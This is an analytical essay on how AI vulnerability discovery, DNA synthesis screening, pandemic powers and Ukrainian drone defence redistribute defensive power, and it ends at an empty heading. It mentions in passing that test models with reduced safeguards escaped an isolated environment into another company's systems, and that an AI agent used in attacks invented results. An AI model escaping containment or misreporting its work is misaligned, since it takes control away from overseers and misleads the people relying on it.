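Responsibility for cyber defence is divided among many organisations, much as the Dutch water boards divided responsibility for their dikes, but cyber defence has far fewer inspectors. Companies, hospitals and ministries each defend their own systems, which run mostly on software that somebody else wrote. AI has made it much cheaper to find vulnerabilities in that software.

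### What the models can do

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to complete and a simulated industrial control system that takes seven. The models got further with more computing power per attempt, and AISI found no level at which adding more stopped helping. Each tenfold increase in computing added roughly the same amount of progress. To illustrate with invented figures, if £10 of computing got a model through 8 steps and £100 got it through 13, £1,000 would get it through about 18. Attackers can therefore get further by spending more on computing instead of acquiring skill, though each further step costs more than the last.

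*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an NCSC report from March that put the cost of a full attempt at a simulated corporate attack at about £65. No public model could then finish one. By early May, Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step simulation in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). In a joint British and American assessment in July, the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, succeeded once. Kimi K3 did worse on a test of turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, where the best closed models achieved the most serious result on about 20 flaws and Kimi K3 on none. By December, the closed models had improved again, as results on AISI's newer and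 harder simulation showed.

Real attacks have been less impressive. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and the AI sometimes invented results, which its operators then had to check. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and systems missing available patches. If so, defence depends heavily on how quickly fixes reach the people who need them.

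### One flaw, from discovery to repair

wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library, a piece of free software that billions of devices use to keep their connections private. In spring 2026 Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker forge security certificates and run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have since patched it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the programme through which the company looks for such flaws, describes the usual path from discovery to repair.

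The finder of a flaw first decides whom to tell. By convention, finders report a flaw privately and publish it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner. Finding flaws is a best-shot task, because one good search is enough to protect everyone and a hundred poorer ones add little. One good search is also enough for an attacker to find a flaw to exploit.

Someone then has to check whether the flaw is real. Anthropic pays for much of this work, and six outside security firms do most of it. Each reviewer's hours add to the total, so checking follows the summed rule. Of 1,752 findings the model had rated serious, the reviewers confirmed 91% as real and 62% as serious.

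Next, the people who maintain the software decide whether they agree, and write a patch or accept someone else's. Many are volunteers, and neither Anthropic nor any government can order them to hurry. They take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. Each flaw needs only one good patch, but the same people have thousands of flaws to deal with, so overall progress depends on the total hours they can give.

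A company that has built the library into a router or a camera must then add the fix to its own product, and every user must install it. Within one network this is a weakest-link task, since a single unpatched device may let an attacker in. Separate organisations depend on one another less. A hospital that has installed the patch is safer even if another hospital hasn't, unless the two share a supplier or a network.

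National agencies mostly coordinate defence. The US government pays for the CVE list, which gives each publicly known security flaw a shared reference number. In April 2025 the contract for running it came within a day of expiring. CISA, the US cyber agency, also lists the flaws that attackers are using and orders civilian federal agencies to fix them by a deadline, but that order doesn't bind a private hospital. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, reaches further into the private sector by obliging manufacturers to supply security updates and report flaws that attackers are using.

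Because these steps follow one another, the slowest one limits the whole process. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws a week, reviewers can check 200 and maintainers can patch 40. Only 40 get repaired each week. If the AI found twice as many, maintainers would still patch only 40, and the queue would grow faster.

### The queue for repairs

By May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The sharpest criticism comes from Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. It reports that Anthropic's public ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 repairs between 8 September and 2 November. *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) relays a more favourable count by the news site The Register. The share of flaws repaired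 depends heavily on which flaws are included in the total.

| Date in 2026 | What the total includes | Total | Repaired | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Serious flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| October | Flaws confirmed as real | 5,674 | 516 | 9% |
| November | Everything on the ledger, including unchecked findings | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

The last row makes the programme look worse than it is, because nobody can patch a flaw before someone has checked and reported it. Anthropic also says that it misses some repairs, since maintainers don't always announce them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 421 repairs on the company's dashboard but 202 in its ledger. Even in the row with the highest share of repairs, six of every seven flaws remain open.

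The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Among flaws for which the ledger gave severity ratings from both Anthropic's model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as minor, with nine still to assess. This is compatible with Anthropic's claimed accuracy of 94%, because that figure covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed, according to the glossary in Anthropic (2026). It also counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complains that the company refuses to release enough detail for others to check its claims, and denies that Mythos is better at this work than other models.

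VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The number would also be low if defenders had fixed dangerous flaws before attackers learned of them, so it can't settle whether the danger was exaggerated.

Owners who search their own code do much better at fixing flaws. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Customers of a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to businesses patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using a publicly available model. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, without having to persuade someone else to do it. Repair, the step that delays the rest, therefore seems to go better when the organisation that finds a flaw can also fix it.

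### Who gets the strongest models

Finding flaws is far more centralized than fixing them. Anthropic launched its programme in April 2026 with an announcement also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, but not to the general public. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes the addition in June of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a report that these countries were friendly to the United States, such as Japan, India and France.

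The partners' results are large but hard to check. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's figures come from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic itself extrapolated to reach its claim that the true impact is at least five times larger.

OpenAI argued for wider access to AI cyber tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* described three levels in the company's Trusted Access for Cyber programme: the ordinary public model, a version with looser filters for defensive work, and a specialised model for authorised tests of other people's security. In a statement reported in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026), OpenAI contrasted this approach with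 restricting such tools to a very small group of approved partners.

Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. In October it replaced the partner list with three levels of access of its own. Small firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the lowest, and Anthropic aims to answer within days. On a test of 50 cyber tasks, the company's safeguards blocked all 50 for an ordinary customer and 46 for a user at the lowest level. They blocked none at the middle level, which is open only to organisations, and the model completed 34 of the tasks there.

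Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this as a new centre of power, because the AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that Anthropic turns away has no say in the decision, and its competitors may already have the model. Anthropic itself suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such work.

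The companies also learn a great deal about weaknesses in software. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data. In November its ledger contained more than 30,000 unpublished findings, and as of September fewer than one in ten had reached a maintainer. Many may be false or trivial, but a private company probably now knows of more unrepaired weaknesses in the world's shared software than most governments do. Anyone who stole the ledger would also learn of them.

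Firms that hold such models can cause harm accidentally. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several models it was testing with reduced safeguards had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who failed to isolate the test properly. People exposed to such accidents would want some say over how OpenAI tests its models, but most of the world has none.

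### A letter from Washington

The US government can overrule AI companies on who may use their models. On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, whether abroad or living in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department exempted some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos on 26 June, and international users regained access to Fable on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

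The department relied on an export law from 2018, published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. The letter is a real example of a power that costs the government little money to use, so an annual vote on taxes does little to restrain it. Woodward and Rogoyski add that other leading developers have reportedly agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems.

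Most countries have no comparable leverage. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all of the 50 top-ranked models. A hospital in a third country could therefore lose its best defensive tool because of a decision that neither it nor its government had any part in. Such countries are in a similar position to the Aegean cities that relied on the Athenian fleet, though most never had an equivalent capability of their own to give up.

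A state that depends on foreign AI models could instead run open-weight models on its own computers for its government and essential services. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost between tens and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. No foreign government can switch off a copy that the state already holds. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, but sorting through activity logs or deciding which patches to install first doesn't require the best. Dependence has also driven states to build alternatives in the past. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, even though the United States was an ally and offered GPS free of charge.

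The danger lies mostly in the future, as Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge, because basic security failures still account for most successful break-ins. A country that lost access to Mythos for three weeks could still fix failures of this kind, such as unchanged default passwords.

### Defence in many hands

Much of the daily work of defence remains widely distributed. AISI used AI to test its own systems and found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could have reached other people's data. Its engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding the route took less than £150 of computing, and the whole project cost under £1,000. Buterin's d/acc programme favours this kind of cheap, local defence, although here it depended on a frontier model that somebody else had built.

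Organisations in the same industry also warn one another. American banks set up a centre for sharing information about attacks in 1999, and other industries have followed. Detection in such a group is close to best-shot, because the first bank to recognise an attack can alert all the rest. Members can exclude a bank that won't pay, which solves the free-riding problem for banks but works badly for bodies with little money. The US government stopped funding the equivalent centre for state and local governments in September 2025, and the centre began charging its members. The small towns most likely to drop out are also among those least able to defend themselves, a problem that aid would address under Varian's model.

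Estonia has gone furthest in organising volunteers. After a wave of attacks on its government, banks and newspapers in 2007, computer specialists who had helped with the response formed the core of a cyber unit within the Estonian Defence League, the country's volunteer defence force. The government formally established the unit in 2011. Its members keep their ordinary jobs, train together and can help public bodies in a crisis. The arrangement spreads skill and labour widely but leaves command with the state, much as a militia does. It is very hard to count the attacks that the unit has prevented.

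Open-weight models could also give defenders such as hospital technicians the strongest tools, but attackers would get them too. In July 2026 Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta, Mozilla and other organisations argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The leading closed-model developers were not among the original signatories. Both camps have products to sell, and the statement is an argument about what defenders need, not evidence of how many already use such models.

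The weakest organisations may gain the least from this. A small clinic with an old computer system and no security staff can't use a better model, whoever controls it. The spending hasn't favoured repairs either. At the launch, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits and gave $4 million in cash to open-source organisations. It added another $35 million for open-source security in August, but The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that this was also in credits. Credits can pay for scans and draft patches, but not for the time volunteers spend reviewing them.

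### Where power has moved

Some power has moved to firms, and the US government has shown that it can override them. Both changes concern access to the best tools for finding flaws, where we would expect centralisation under the best-shot rule. Thousands of maintainers, manufacturers and users still do the repairs. Anthropic has had to ask, wait and sometimes accept a refusal, which is good evidence that control over finding flaws doesn't bring control over fixing them.

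Competition also limits what a firm can do with its position. If open-weight models stay only months behind, a defender refused by every company would soon have a comparable tool. Attackers would have it by then too, so the power to choose who gets access first is real but short-lived. The Commerce Department's power doesn't lapse in the same way, because the law behind the June letter remains in force and will also apply to the next model.

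It is much less clear whether restricted access made anyone safer. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to everybody in April, or to nobody. If break-ins stay rare, the chosen defenders may have used their head start well, or the threat may have been smaller than Anthropic believed. Comparing Anthropic's narrow programme with OpenAI's broader one wouldn't help much, since their models and customers differed and many organisations could use both.

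Anthropic could run a better test by reporting flaws of similar severity in random order. Most of its findings already go unreported for months, so some projects have to hear last. Researchers could then compare how often attackers struck the projects that heard early and those that heard late. This would not change the total number of reports, and it would give the first fair measure of how much the head start helps.

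## Defence against biological attack and epidemics

An infected patient can carry a disease from one hospital to another, whereas an unpatched flaw in one hospital's software does little harm to the next. Governments therefore try to stop epidemics at several points. They can keep dangerous genetic material away from people who would misuse it, detect the first cases, vaccinate people, and slow the spread with clean air, masks or limits on movement. These measures differ greatly in how much authority they require.

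### Screening orders for DNA

AI may help an attacker design a pathogen, but the attacker still needs physical genetic material. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders compares each one with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer is legitimate. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private groups developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s. The US government issued its first screening guidance in 2010.

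Screening is close to a weakest-link defence, because one supplier's refusal protects nobody if another fills the same order. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Actual coverage is probably better, since some firms may screen without announcing it and the large suppliers commonly screen. But screening also fails at firms that practise it. In one test the article cites, most of the suppliers that a fictitious organisation approached shipped material they should have questioned.

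On Hirshleifer's island, each community had good reason to raise its dike, because its own land would flood. A DNA supplier has much less reason to screen, because it bears the cost and may lose customers to a cheaper competitor, while an attack would mostly harm other people. Varian's remedy was to aid members with high costs, and some such aid already exists. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes a shared screening tool, the Common Mechanism, meant to give suppliers everywhere the same baseline. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, say that free tools have cut costs significantly, and cite a British estimate that screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent.

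Unlike the sea, which floods in wherever a dike is low, a human attacker has to guess where a defence is weak. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and attackers to be unable to tell which firms are lax. Under those conditions, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have about a 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, chance of being detected. If the attacker knew which firms didn't screen, the chance would be close to zero. But this secrecy would also keep the public from seeing which firms are lax, whereas members of the Dutch water boards could see which sections of dike were crumbling. A confidential inspector could test every supplier, though the public would then have to trust the inspector.

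### The law in late 2026

The United States has moved furthest on DNA screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screening tools. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

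The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories. About 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening to the whole market, and a coalition that includes the heads of the major AI laboratories calls for such a law in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*. A later president could also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on available funding.

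The European Union has no binding rule on synthetic DNA screening in force. The European Commission proposed one in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, and health ministers first debated the regulation on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) write that the proposal would require every business selling or making synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with audits by national governments and fines of up to 5% of a firm's annual global revenue. They expect it to be adopted in 2027.

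Britain relies on voluntary guidance, the government's 2024 *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. The American advocacy group ARI (2026) noted in January that ministers had promised to consider making screening mandatory. They were still considering it in August, according to Internet Info Agency's *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* (2026).

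One government's rules can have effects well beyond its borders. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make up 30 to 40% of the world market, and that rules for the American market could affect about half of global orders because foreign suppliers want to sell there. The November policy will affect fewer orders because it covers only federally funded buyers.

These rules give officials power over suppliers and laboratories, but not over the general public. In the United States, a researcher who violates them can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can also count against the researcher's whole institution. An administration might use these penalties to punish a particular university.

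### Checking an order without reading it

Screening DNA orders could expose valuable research to outsiders, and publishing a complete list of dangerous sequences would itself be risky. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, offers a free service designed to avoid both problems. The supplier's computer scrambles each order and sends it to several servers, which each hold and apply only part of a secret key. The system then compares the result with a list of hazards scrambled in the same way. The supplier learns whether there is a match but never sees the full list, and SecureDNA never sees the unscrambled order.

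A worldwide check on orders for synthetic DNA doesn't require a central body that can read them all, because the system can be set up so that several parties must act together to unlock it. Someone must still decide which sequences go on the list of dangerous ones, however, and outsiders can't easily check that list if it is secret.

Competing firms can also repair a shared weakness without a government telling them to. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that screening software missed. They privately told the software's makers and helped them improve it before publishing, and they restricted access to the riskiest details. The improved software caught most, but not all, of the designs judged most likely to work. This repair was faster than many of the repairs Anthropic has asked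 for, probably because only a few organisations make screening software and they could change their own code. Zakaria and colleagues, two of whom work for organisations that provide screening tools, note that later tests found differences between products.

### Early warning and clean air

Disease surveillance is closer to a summed defence. A bank that recognises a cyberattack can alert other banks at once, but the first cases of a new disease may look like flu, so health officials need reports from many clinics and samples from many sewers. Suppose each monitoring site has a 5% chance of detecting an outbreak in a given week. The chance that at least one site detects it that week is 40% with ten sites and 92% with fifty.

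Cities, universities and hospitals can run these sites themselves, as long as they use comparable methods and someone pools the results. In the American wastewater network, local utilities take samples, and health departments send data to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

A central agency can do harm if it also controls who may test. In February 2020 the CDC distributed faulty coronavirus tests, while federal rules made it hard for other laboratories to use their own. Researchers running a flu study in Seattle tested their samples without official approval and found the virus in a teenager who hadn't travelled, which suggested it was already spreading locally. The government relaxed the rules a few days later.

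Countries also need a reason to report what they find. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of governments banned travellers from southern Africa. The World Health Organization (WHO) advised against such bans but had no power to stop them.

Filtering indoor air requires the least authority, because a building's owner can protect the people inside regardless of what the neighbours do. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months. In this scenario, buildings have air filters, and 60% of people wear masks when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive.

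Voluntary measures could be enough to stop some pathogens but not others, as a simplified calculation shows. An outbreak shrinks if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose each case would normally infect 3 people, filtering halves that to 1.5, and the 60% who follow the advice infect nobody. Each case then infects 0.6 people on average, without anyone forcing the other 40% to do anything. For a disease as contagious as measles, with perhaps 12 infections per case, the same measures only reduce the average to 2.4, and the outbreak keeps growing.

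### Vaccines and the case against the centre

Vaccine design is a best-shot task, but nobody knows in advance which design will work. If six independent candidates each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. A sensible approach is to raise the money centrally and spread it among several designers.

In 2020, the American government spent more than $10 billion on several competing vaccines through Operation Warp Speed. Moderna developed its vaccine largely with public money. Pfizer took no American development funds, but it had an advance order worth nearly $2 billion, and its partner BioNTech received a German grant.

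In 2022, Oliver Watson and colleagues published a model estimating that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or 19.8 million if unreported COVID-19 deaths are included. John Ioannidis and colleagues, who assumed a much lower risk of death from infection, estimated that the vaccines prevented about 2.5 million deaths from 2020 to 2024. Even the lower estimate would make the vaccines one of the great successes of central funding.

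Buterin nonetheless argues that central authorities are often a source of risk. He says that government-funded research may have caused the pandemic, that the WHO took years to accept that the virus was airborne, and that coercive distancing rules and vaccine mandates produced a lasting backlash. The first claim is weak because the origin of the virus remains in dispute. The second is much stronger. The WHO announced in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne, and did not plainly call it airborne until December 2021, but Japan's government was already warning people about closed and crowded spaces in March 2020. This is a good argument for having several health authorities that can disagree, but not for abolishing them.

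Buterin hopes that medical facilities everywhere will be able to make vaccines from open-source instructions. However, testing vaccines seems harder to decentralise than designing them. A volunteer group called RaDVaC published an open-source Covid-19 vaccine design in 2020, and some members took the vaccine themselves, but no large trial established that it worked. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine trial, by comparison, had about 30,000 participants.

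Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), considers DNA screening necessary but wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

### The plague boards that stayed

Restricting movement takes the most coercion. Keeping a disease out altogether is a weakest-link task. One infected traveller can start an outbreak, so officials have to be able to stop everybody. Italian cities gave officials such powers centuries ago, and the economic historian Carlo Cipolla traced the later history of those powers in *Public Health and the Medical Profession in the Renaissance* (1976).

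When the Black Death arrived in 1348, Venice appointed three men to deal with it and Florence appointed eight. These were temporary posts. But plague kept coming back, and by the middle of the sixteenth century the major cities of northern Italy had permanent health boards. Venice set one up in 1486 and Florence in 1527. The boards could close roads, shut families in their homes and burn their goods. They made rules, enforced them and judged offenders. Between epidemics they supervised food markets, burials, sewers, inns, beggars and physicians.

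As with Carneiro's war leader, a recurring danger made temporary powers permanent. But the members of Venice's health board were nobles elected for one-year terms, so no one man kept the office when it became permanent. Milan's board answered to the duke. The boards gave governments much more control over daily life, but each state's existing constitution largely determined who held that control.

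It is harder to say how many lives the health boards saved. Plague killed about a third of Venice's people in 1630 and 1631, although the city had had a permanent board for nearly 150 years. The disease later disappeared from Italy, but historians disagree about how much quarantine contributed.

### Federal and unitary states in the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, federations, whose regions have powers of their own, did not do reliably better or worse than unitary states, where the national government has the final say. Unitary New Zealand and federal Australia both closed their borders early and had few, if any, more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. Unitary Peru and federal Mexico had some of the world's worst death tolls. Geography, income, hospitals and the age of the population also affected these results, and there are only about 25 federations, so statistical comparisons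 can't easily separate the causes.

A 2022 study in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared 177 countries up to September 2021. Official scores for pandemic preparedness didn't meaningfully predict infection rates, but higher trust was associated with lower rates. If the link is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections by about 40%, and doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by about 13%. It is very uncertain whether the link is causal, because trust may partly reflect good government or low inequality.

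Death rates also varied widely within one federation. A related study of American states found that deaths between January 2020 and July 2022, adjusted for age and existing illness, ranged from 147 per 100,000 people in Hawaii to 581 in Arizona. All the states had the same president and access to the same vaccines.

Constitutions are also a poor guide to who made the decisions. The Swiss federal government took over most pandemic policy from the cantons on 16 March 2020 and gave much of it back on 19 June. That autumn many cantons were slow to act, and deaths rose steeply before the federal government imposed national rules again. This is fair evidence that divided authority can cause delay, although England, where one government set the rules, also acted late that autumn. Swiss voters kept a check on the centralized powers because they could vote on the country's COVID-19 law, which they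 approved in three referendums.

### Emergency powers and later decline

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016, using data from V-Dem, a research project in which experts rate each country's political institutions. They found that democracies were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. If the normal risk were 4% a year, it would rise to 7%. But the state of emergency may not be the cause. Governments declare emergencies during crises that can damage democracy anyway, and a leader who already wants more power has a reason to declare one.

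During the Covid-19 pandemic, V-Dem researchers tracked seven kinds of violation of democratic standards in 144 countries, including emergency measures with no time limit and restrictions on the media. By the end of 2020 they had recorded major violations in nine democracies and moderate ones in 23. Countries with more violations didn't have lower death rates, which counts against the claim that an epidemic forces people to choose between democracy and safety. The governments most willing to break the rules were probably also more likely to hide deaths, which would have made their results look better than they were.

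The pandemic's longer-term effect on democracy is harder to isolate. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no expiry date. Parliament ended that arrangement in June, but the government later obtained new emergency powers, and in 2022 it cited the war in Ukraine as grounds for keeping them. The pandemic gave the government a new legal tool, but Hungary's democracy ratings had already been falling for a decade.

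Older health laws can matter more than new emergency ones. The American government used a law from 1944 to expel migrants more than 2.8 million times between March 2020 and May 2023. By then, it had dropped most other pandemic restrictions. Britain's Coronavirus Act limited most of its temporary powers to two years, but ministers imposed England's lockdowns mainly under a public health law from 1984, which is still in force.

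## Defence against drones

Unlike vaccines, which protect people wherever they go, air defences protect only the places within their range. A country under drone attack must therefore either guess where the drones will go or defend many places at once. It must also keep its costs close to the attacker's, or it will run out of money or missiles first.

### What it costs to stop a drone

Russia's main long-range drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russian factories now build thousands of each month. Reed (2026) gives its range as 1,000 to 2,500 km, enough to reach anywhere in Ukraine, and puts the price of a Russian-made one at about $70,000 in 2025.

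A modern Patriot missile costs about $4 million, according to the Modern War Institute, and Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US* reports that American crews fire at least two at each target. Stopping all hundred drones this way would cost $800 million, or 114 times the cost of the attack. The Sting, an interceptor drone made by the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, costs at most $2,500, according to the trade site Warrior Maven. Even if crews used three Stings for every Shahed, they would spend $750,000, about a ninth of what the attacker spent. A better defence reversed the balance here, as it did in the example of the ladders and the forked poles.

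The Modern War Institute objects that a missile's cost should be compared with the loss it prevents, not with the drone's price. This is right for a single drone. A Wild Hornets representative interviewed about company-run air defence in *Як приватна ППО може захистити бізнеси від дронів* (Широкун, 2026) said that one Shahed can destroy a site worth $50 million, and $8 million of missiles would be cheap by comparison. But the attacker can send another hundred drones next week, and few defenders could pay $800 million each time.

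Even with cheap interceptors, a large area is expensive to defend. The same representative said that crews need to meet a drone 30 to 50 km from the factory, and described a protective ring with a radius of 35 km. Such a ring is about 220 km long. If one crew can watch 10 km of it and costs $300,000 a year, the ring needs 22 crews, who cost $6.6 million a year before they launch any interceptors. That is $330,000 per drone if 20 come in a year, or $6,600 if 1,000 come. The ring encloses about 3,800 square kilometres, so it makes far more sense for a city and its industries to share one than for each factory to build its own.

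### Who shoots in Ukraine

By late 2026 Ukraine had several layers of defence under different kinds of control. The air force has radars, missile batteries and fighter aircraft. Mobile fire teams, usually soldiers with machine guns on pickup trucks, wait along the drones' likely routes. Other military crews fly interceptor drones or jam the attackers' navigation. Some of the shooters are part-time volunteers. In Bucha, near Kyiv, a unit of mostly women with ordinary jobs has hunted drones with Second World War machine guns.

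Companies joined Ukraine's air defence in the spring of 2026, under a government decree from the previous November. The Defence Ministry had authorised 30 by June (Savić, 2026, *Ukraine's 'Private Air Shield' Expands as 30 Companies Get Defense Ministry Go-Ahead*), and nearly 100 had joined by mid-October. The companies pay for their own teams. Nova Post, a parcel delivery firm, said its team had already shot down Shahed drones (Murdoch, 2026, *Postal service Nova Post says it has already shot down Russian Shahed*). Wild Hornets funds its unit from weapon sales and uses it to test those weapons.

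Army units also choose much of their own equipment. Under a government scheme, they earn points for strikes they can prove with video, and spend the points on drones in an online market. The state supplies the money and decides how many points each kind of target is worth, but doesn't have to know which drone works best on a particular stretch of front. The obvious weakness is that units earn no points for work a camera can't record.

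This arrangement produced cheap interceptors quickly, but it was slower to deal with the next threat, jet-powered drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, and blames Ukraine's political and military leaders for not foreseeing this. The jets can fly at up to 600 km/h, compared with about 185 km/h for an ordinary Shahed, so they can cross the 35 km from the ring to the factory in three and a half minutes instead of eleven. Some mobile fire teams had as little as six seconds to react, down from about a minute (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*).

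By September, twenty Ukrainian firms were competing to build an interceptor for Russia's jet-powered Shaheds, according to *Twenty Ukrainian firms are racing to catch Russia's jet-powered Shaheds* (Mukhina, 2026). But in early December the commander-in-chief was still waiting for a cheap interceptor in large numbers, Militarnyi's *From FPV Drones to Ballistic Missiles* (2026) reports. Having many designers improves the chance that one succeeds, much as it did with vaccines. Somebody must still place the large early order, and only the state or its foreign backers have enough money to do that.

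### What stays with the air force

Wild Hornets' representative said that a company unit depends heavily on the military. The armed forces supply the radar picture and each target's coordinates, because private firms have no access to such technology. The company agrees its firing positions with the command, and its crews carry out the air force's tasks for the whole region, not just for one plant.

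One practical reason for requiring central permission to fire is that Ukrainian F-16s hunt jet drones in the same sky, and a factory gunner who doesn't know where the F-16s are could shoot one of them down. The government is now centralizing command further. Урядовий кур'єр's *Підвищити ефективність збиття ворожих снарядів* (2026) describes the ministry's work to connect different air defence weapons in one battle-management system.

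Detection is more mixed. Swedish-supplied radar aircraft and thousands of cheap microphones on poles, which pick up the sound of a drone's engine, both add to the national picture. Anyone with a smartphone can also report a drone through an app. These reports become much more useful once somebody combines them, since a single microphone can pick up a passing drone but can't show where it is heading.

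Ukraine's deepest dependence is on foreign missiles. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports a Kyiv Post analysis of air force data that counted 26 interceptions between September and November. If 26 is 8%, Russia fired about 325 missiles. Firing two Patriots at each would have taken 650 in three months. The American factory was making 600 a year when its owner agreed in January to expand production, according to Militarnyi's *The Cost of Interception*. Interceptor drones resemble castles, which a local lord could afford, whereas a Patriot battery is closer to an artillery fortress. But even the Ukrainian state can't afford enough Patriot batteries by itself, and a foreign government decides how many it gets.

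A firm can also pay for an army crew instead of having its own. The Wild Hornets representative considers this one of two sensible choices, the other being gun turrets at the site. It is probably the better use of the money, but it puts the firm in the same position as the Aegean cities that paid Athens instead of sending ships.

### How many drones get through

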